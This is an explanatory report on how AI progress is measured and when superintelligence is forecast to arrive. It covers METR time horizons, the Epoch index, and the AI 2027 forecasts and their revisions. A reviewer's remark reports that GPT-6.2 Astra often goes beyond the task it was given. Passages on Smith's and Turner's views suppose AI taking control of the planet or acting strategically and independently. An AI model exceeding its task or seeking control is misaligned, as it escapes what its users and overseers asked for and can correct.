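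Naam makes a strong case that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of the jobs people can safely hand over to AI. His evidence on the rate of progress is weaker. OpenAI cautions that its researchers changed which tasks they delegated, which could bias the trend in either direction. A new model will look worse than it is if researchers trust it with harder jobs, and better if they have learned which jobs suit it.

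Results also vary by kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write inference code, which runs finished models. Some researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to check closely. Yet 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. An assistant that often fails can still be worth more than a person if it is fast and runs in many copies. In October, the average researcher had agents doing 5.7 working days' worth of activity each calendar day.

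Epoch AI tried six current models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of ability.

METR has also tried to measure the gap in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut the training time by another 1%. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the record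 by about 1% and 1.5%. Both are older than today's leading models, and the human cost is a rough estimate based on interviews with two contributors and an AI's assessment of each improvement. A big advantage of this measure over a pass mark is that it shows people overtaking AI as the easy improvements run out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (37 when Todd described it in 2026). It uses an item response model to place AI models and benchmarks on the same scale.

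Suppose one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and a second model takes the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links them, so Epoch AI can estimate how the first model would do on the hard test without running it. With enough such links, the fit gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability:

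chance of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b))

As in the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability (θ) and the question's difficulty (b). The extra number, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Epoch AI's predictions depend only on the gaps between numbers on its scale, so it has to choose where the scale sits, as chess rating organizations do. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, every prediction would be the same, but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rather than 15% higher. Both reference points are AI models, so a score of 150 doesn't show what a person would score.

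The scale is good for measuring the pace of change. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a fixed date. It then compared how well the curves predicted later models, mainly over the following six months. Testing the curves on later models guards against choosing a dramatic one only because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

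Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

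WeirdML V2 was the exception, with progress that fit a single straight line. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which developers have not trained their models much. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have worked hardest to improve. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not be general.

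Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend for the ECI, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses more coding and agent tasks, it seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought Anthropic might simply have been catching up after lagging behind. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR more recently estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

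OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the published values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Mowshowitz's explanation is that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from the later training, which perplexity leaves out.

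### Where AI has caught up or pulled ahead

Forecasting allows a direct comparison between people and AI, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. A team of skilled professionals is much harder to match than an average person. Still, these scores can't be turned into an intelligence multiplier, because dividing 20 by 0.26 would not show how much more intelligent the bots have become.

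In theoretical physics, AI has nearly reached the maximum score on a test designed for experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The score shows that the model can do such calculations, but not how much further its ability extends, because even a far more capable system could gain only one more point.

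The most striking result is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. The comparison group is every mathematician who attempted the problem in 167 years. Alexandr Wang of Meta took the proof as evidence that machines are becoming smarter than the best human experts, according to Mint.

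That is a reasonable conclusion for mathematics, though a mathematician took part. But the proof shows only whether AI or people are ahead, not by how much. People had not solved the problem, so there is no human time or score to compare against.

### Where people still lead

The newest METR tests include work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

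Today's systems are also weak at understanding what someone wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user meant, and often goes beyond the task it was given. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

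OpenAI's researchers still see themselves as the main source of ideas. Those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. By November, some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

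AI systems performed far worse on physical and visual tasks than on coding when METR last compared them. In January 2026 the METR author estimated that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software and about two minutes on making coffee in a real kitchen. Newer models have probably improved on both.

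This pattern probably arises because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and proofs. It works much less well when success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also need automatic scoring, so they contain mainly tasks that developers can train for most easily. A model's average benchmark score therefore tends to overstate its overall ability.

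A single multiplier can't describe such an uneven profile, because its value depends on how much weight each skill gets. If an AI solves physics problems at a thousandth of an expert's price but produces no useful evaluations, averaging its multipliers of 1,000 and zero would not help anyone decide which job to give it.

### Has superintelligence already arrived?

On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The post, as Mint quotes it, includes no definition or evidence, so the claim is hard to assess.

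In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent because language models add roughly human-level language, concepts and recognition of complex patterns to computers' superhuman memory and speed. Computers had that memory and speed long before language models, but could not use them on most intellectual work without these other abilities. The combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, hold expertise in every field at once and work without rest, which no person can do.

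Smith accepts that people are still better than AI at some things, but he argues that the same is true of animals compared with people. He writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than we do and that his rabbit hears better than he does, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent. He thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgment and intuition but could still surpass us overall through speed and memory.

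NDTV reports a more cautious view from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner says AI is already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but remains "spiky", with weaknesses in common sense. He estimates that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He thinks the important question is whether AI acquires the mix of abilities that would let it act strategically and independently, and he singles out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity.

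The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to METR's estimate for Mythos Preview by pointing out that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He saw no evidence that the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence. Later results in physics, forecasting and mathematics weaken his point about software, but Naam's estimates of 80% horizons for real work still support his point about reliability.

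On the usual definitions, Smith and Musk are wrong about today's systems. Bostrom requires an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, and DeepMind's standard is higher still. A model that does Epoch AI's work less well than an ordinary employee meets neither. Smith can fairly answer that his test is different and requires only superhuman ability in enough important respects, but it is hard to say how much is enough. In the 1970s, a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than any person could, and Smith does not call that computer superintelligent.

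Smith's comparison with animals suggests using dominance as the test, since people came to dominate other species without surpassing them at everything. AI does not yet meet that standard either. Smith bets that it could take control of the planet today if it also had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. It has none of these in full. Long-term memory is a cognitive ability, so AI falls short in cognition as well as equipment.

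## When do published forecasts expect superintelligence?

The earliest well-known forecasts have AI surpassing top human experts at virtually everything in 2027 or 2028. The newest large survey of AI researchers gives 2042 for a similar milestone, but 2098 when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. None of these forecasts uses DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with large groups of experts, so dates for reaching it would presumably be later.

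### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most detailed forecasts, divides the path to superintelligence into steps. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), which can do all of an AI company's programming. An AI qualifies if the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

An Automated Coder can set up experiments quickly, but people may still be better at choosing which ones to run. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also make that choice, because its research taste matches the best human researcher's. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must also match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work unrelated to AI. The forecasters call TED-AI AGI too, though it is a far higher bar than matching a typical person. Their final milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI).

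The AI Futures Project's model mainly tracks how well AI can do AI research. The project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than those for the first two milestones.

### Why "2027" was not a median

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research until it produces superintelligence around the end of 2027. The title refers to the year they thought most likely (the mode), but their median forecasts were later.

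Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is in 2030. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the technology cannot arrive before today but may be delayed for decades.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, and his co-authors' medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

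In December 2025 the project published a new model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. A lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding contributed more to the change than new evidence did. Eli Lifland, another co-author, set his median for full coding automation at mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

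Several newspapers reported the change as a long delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, but also quoted Kokotajlo as saying his timelines had always been longer than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed three errors in such reports. Some implied that the scenario's authors had been confident of 2027, some compared an old "most likely" year with the output of a new model, and some attributed that output to Kokotajlo when the website was showing results for Lifland's settings.

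Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both had previously made much larger revisions toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024.

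### Projecting coding automation from time horizons

The December 2025 model extended METR's trend in time horizons until it reached the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo at first required an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans three working years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that he cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

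A simple version of the calculation starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 500 times as long, or nine doublings. At four months each, nine doublings take three years, until April 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, from a model in which AI also speeds up its own development and later doublings can take less time. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the same update.

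The required horizon is a guess, and nobody knows whether any finite horizon is enough. Raising the requirement from one year back to three would add about six months to the simple calculation. People also disagree strongly about how much faster the later doublings will be. For these reasons, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods in August.

### Productivity and revenue

The forecasters' preferred method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

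months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which is probably an overestimate. If the other two numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives in about April 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

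The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. An earlier, cruder version extended only revenue growth. It started from about $20 billion and assumed growth of 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project conceded there was "something silly" about this, since every fast-growing technology sector so far has levelled off.

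All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to each of them, and the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

The chart in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three authors' overall forecasts for AC, after adjustments for what the model leaves out:

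| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, but they disagree most about how late it could be. Lifland gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2070, while Kokotajlo gives the same chance that it arrives after April 2030. Lifland gives later dates than the model mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and training data may run short.

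### How AI 2027 has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the many numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote, with what had happened. They concluded in February that progress on quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August their estimate ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them.

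The pace also gives a way to estimate dates. The scenario's takeoff began around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ended around December. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. At 75%, it would begin in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Adjusting for this moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

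An average like this can hide big differences. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the prediction. The objection was strong in February because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is relevant to whether AI is useful, but it doesn't show that AI speeds up research.

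### The update of 10 November 2026

On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

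All the update's authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI that surpasses top experts (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

The authors used several methods to date SAR:

- They extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs.
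- Staff reports of how much AI helps them, extended exponentially, gave mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gave late 2027.
- An estimate based on how much uplift each ECI point adds gave July or December 2027.
- Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. Requiring a slower start in May 2026 as well made the date later.

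Most of these calculations leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so they could be too cautious. But several share sources, such as Anthropic's data or its employees' opinions, and if METR's estimate is too high, more than one of them will be wrong. Lifland and colleagues had not settled on why their model failed to predict the acceleration, which is a reason to be careful about using it to predict what comes next.

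Outsiders cannot check the main evidence either. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from the published report because it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The table shows how the two longest-serving authors' medians have changed. In August the project clarified that its dates assume development at full technical speed. Some authors had already assumed this, but others had not thought much about it, so small differences between forecasts made before and after the clarification may not reflect a change of mind about AI.

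| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

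### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys cover far more people, most of whom are not professional forecasters. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. The group asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much closer to superintelligence than to a typical person's abilities.

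Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the date by which respondents in each round gave a 50% chance:

| Survey year | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected date moved 19 years closer in the eight years between the first and last rounds. The group collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the answers reflect opinion before reasoning models were widespread and before AI began to solve famous mathematical problems. A survey today would probably give an earlier date.

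The same survey asked when machines will be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. In 2023 the gap was larger, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers do not know why the dates are so far apart, though the definitions and questions differ. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the tasks AI is tested on, while "every occupation" makes them think of jobs such as surgeon or priest.

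The form of the question also changes the answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some of its 2,778 respondents for the chance that a milestone would arrive by a given year, and others for the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving. The two versions produced substantially different answers, although they would have produced the same results if people had fixed opinions.

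Analysts then have to turn the answers into a date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If a respondent gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, for example, the probability for 2040 comes from the fitted curve.

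The people who answer these surveys may also not be representative of AI researchers. AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to nearly 20,000 addresses, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers see the newest models first, though they also have financial reasons to believe in fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

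A smaller but more recent survey found shorter timelines. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25. Just over half said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

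### Panels, prediction platforms and forecasting groups

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress best matches what happened. In that scenario, AI can, among other things, do years of research in days or weeks. News reports often describe the result differently, as the experts giving a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

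These are separate quantities. One expert might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and that otherwise no one will. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, though the second expects the rapid scenario to lose the vote. The institute corrected its wording after the blogger titotal pointed out the problem.

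The panel's experts also disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later round of questions, which the panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's November report.

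Anyone can take part on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. An aggregate of forecasts from the two sites put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% when the AI Futures Project cited it in December 2025. The questions define AGI in several ways, some easier to meet than TED-AI, so the date is not directly comparable with the project's own forecasts.

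*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The new date is close to the AI Futures Project's, but it is only partly independent support because both groups changed their forecasts in the same month, after the same METR report.

### Forecasts based on the brain

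An older method estimates how much computing power would match the human brain and when AI developers will have it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system rather than run one, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050.

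Later models added AI's contribution to AI research. One by the researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034. The AI Futures Project thinks the method of comparing computing power with the brain's has a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions of its time, though Moravec's first date is a clear exception. A weakness of the method is that a computer can match the brain's power long before anyone has the software to use it, as Joseph Carlsmith's estimates showed.

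### What people at AI companies predict

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Anthropic has been more specific and expects what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It also pointed out that Anthropic sometimes calls the outcome likely and sometimes only possible, which made it unclear how confident the company was.

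Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted instead that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark on METR's tasks in September 2026, with a time horizon of about a week. But AI agents had not reached it on the real work of OpenAI's researchers by October.

By November 2026, people close to the AI companies were often warning about the next year or two. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, gave three public lectures in a personal capacity. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans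 at almost everything.

Some statements in the news can be mistaken for forecasts of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year". He meant the time left to pass laws, and the deadline for a law can come well before the event it is meant to prevent.

### Forecasters who expect it later

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but not its size. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. In his view, they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because METR's report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. Mowshowitz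 also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Many people outside this fairly small community dispute the premises behind that worry.

Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027* but expects AGI considerably later than Kokotajlo does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than TED-AI. He thinks a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress, and that improvement might be harder at the top of the human range, where AI has less to learn from. He also leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

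Alexander forecasts adoption separately. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Superintelligence could therefore exist for years before it shows up in employment figures.

Ramez Naam makes the best empirical case for later dates. He argues that influential forecasts predict AI will complete tasks several years long as early as 2027, while AI at OpenAI and Google can reliably do only much shorter tasks. If the simple time-horizon calculation starts from his estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI instead of 4 hours, the horizon needs about 13 doublings to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2031, nearly two years later than April 2029.

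Naam would probably consider even that too early, since he finds that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons. But the date could also be too late, because Kokotajlo chose the one-year requirement with METR's tasks in mind. OpenAI's engineers may do in a month what takes METR's outsiders a year, so a shorter horizon on their work could be enough. Cutting the requirement from a year to a month would bring the date forward by over a year.

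### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Nobody can yet check predictions of superintelligence, but shorter-term forecasts by the same people give some indication of their judgement. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

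Most of the panel Todd sits on expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, but they had $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

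The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 28 years earlier than that.

This record is a good reason to doubt the survey's forecast of 2042, but not to move it forward by 28 years. AI has advanced most dramatically in mathematics, and Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. Some forecasts for 2025 alone were also too high. Participants in one forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of that year, but it was 81%.

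Forecasters who predict benchmark scores accurately may still be wrong about superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about superintelligence if one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters, and later scores alone cannot settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize.

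### Why the dates differ

Forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. In April 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was about three years later than his median for AC, using the same model. His reported forecast for "superintelligence" could therefore shift by about three years depending on which milestone a headline means by the word.

The AI Futures Project assumes full-speed development, which also makes its dates earlier than those in a forecast of what will actually happen. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50% with no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 40%. Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to slow down, so they hope TED-AI will arrive later than their dates. If TED-AI has not arrived by 2028 after a long pause, that would not count against their forecast.

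In the surveys, wording alone can move the median by half a century, more than any disagreement between the AI Futures Project's authors. Most survey respondents have probably never had to reconcile their answers with each other, whereas forecasters who publish a model have to state their assumptions and can see what follows from them. This makes the models easier to criticise and correct, but not necessarily right. The large revisions of the past year are a better guide to their uncertainty than any single date.

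The table gives the latest date from each forecaster or group, with the milestone it refers to.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or stated chance | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | 80% range January 2027 to April 2030; full speed |
| Halstead | August 2026 | AC | January 2029 | 80% range January 2027 to January 2050; full speed |
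| Lifland | August 2026 | AC | January 2030 | 80% range June 2027 to October 2070; full speed |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Below 50% in 2027 | Would be surprised by nothing close to it by the end of 2028 |
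| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Previously 2031 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None reported |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Powerful AI | By early 2027 | Confidence unclear |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Definitions differ |
| Metaculus and Manifold aggregate | December 2025 | AGI, several definitions | 2030 | None reported |
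| Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2025 | "Rapid" scenario by 2030 | 23% | Expected share of panel choosing it |
| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | AGI | 47% say it exists or will within two years | 103 respondents |
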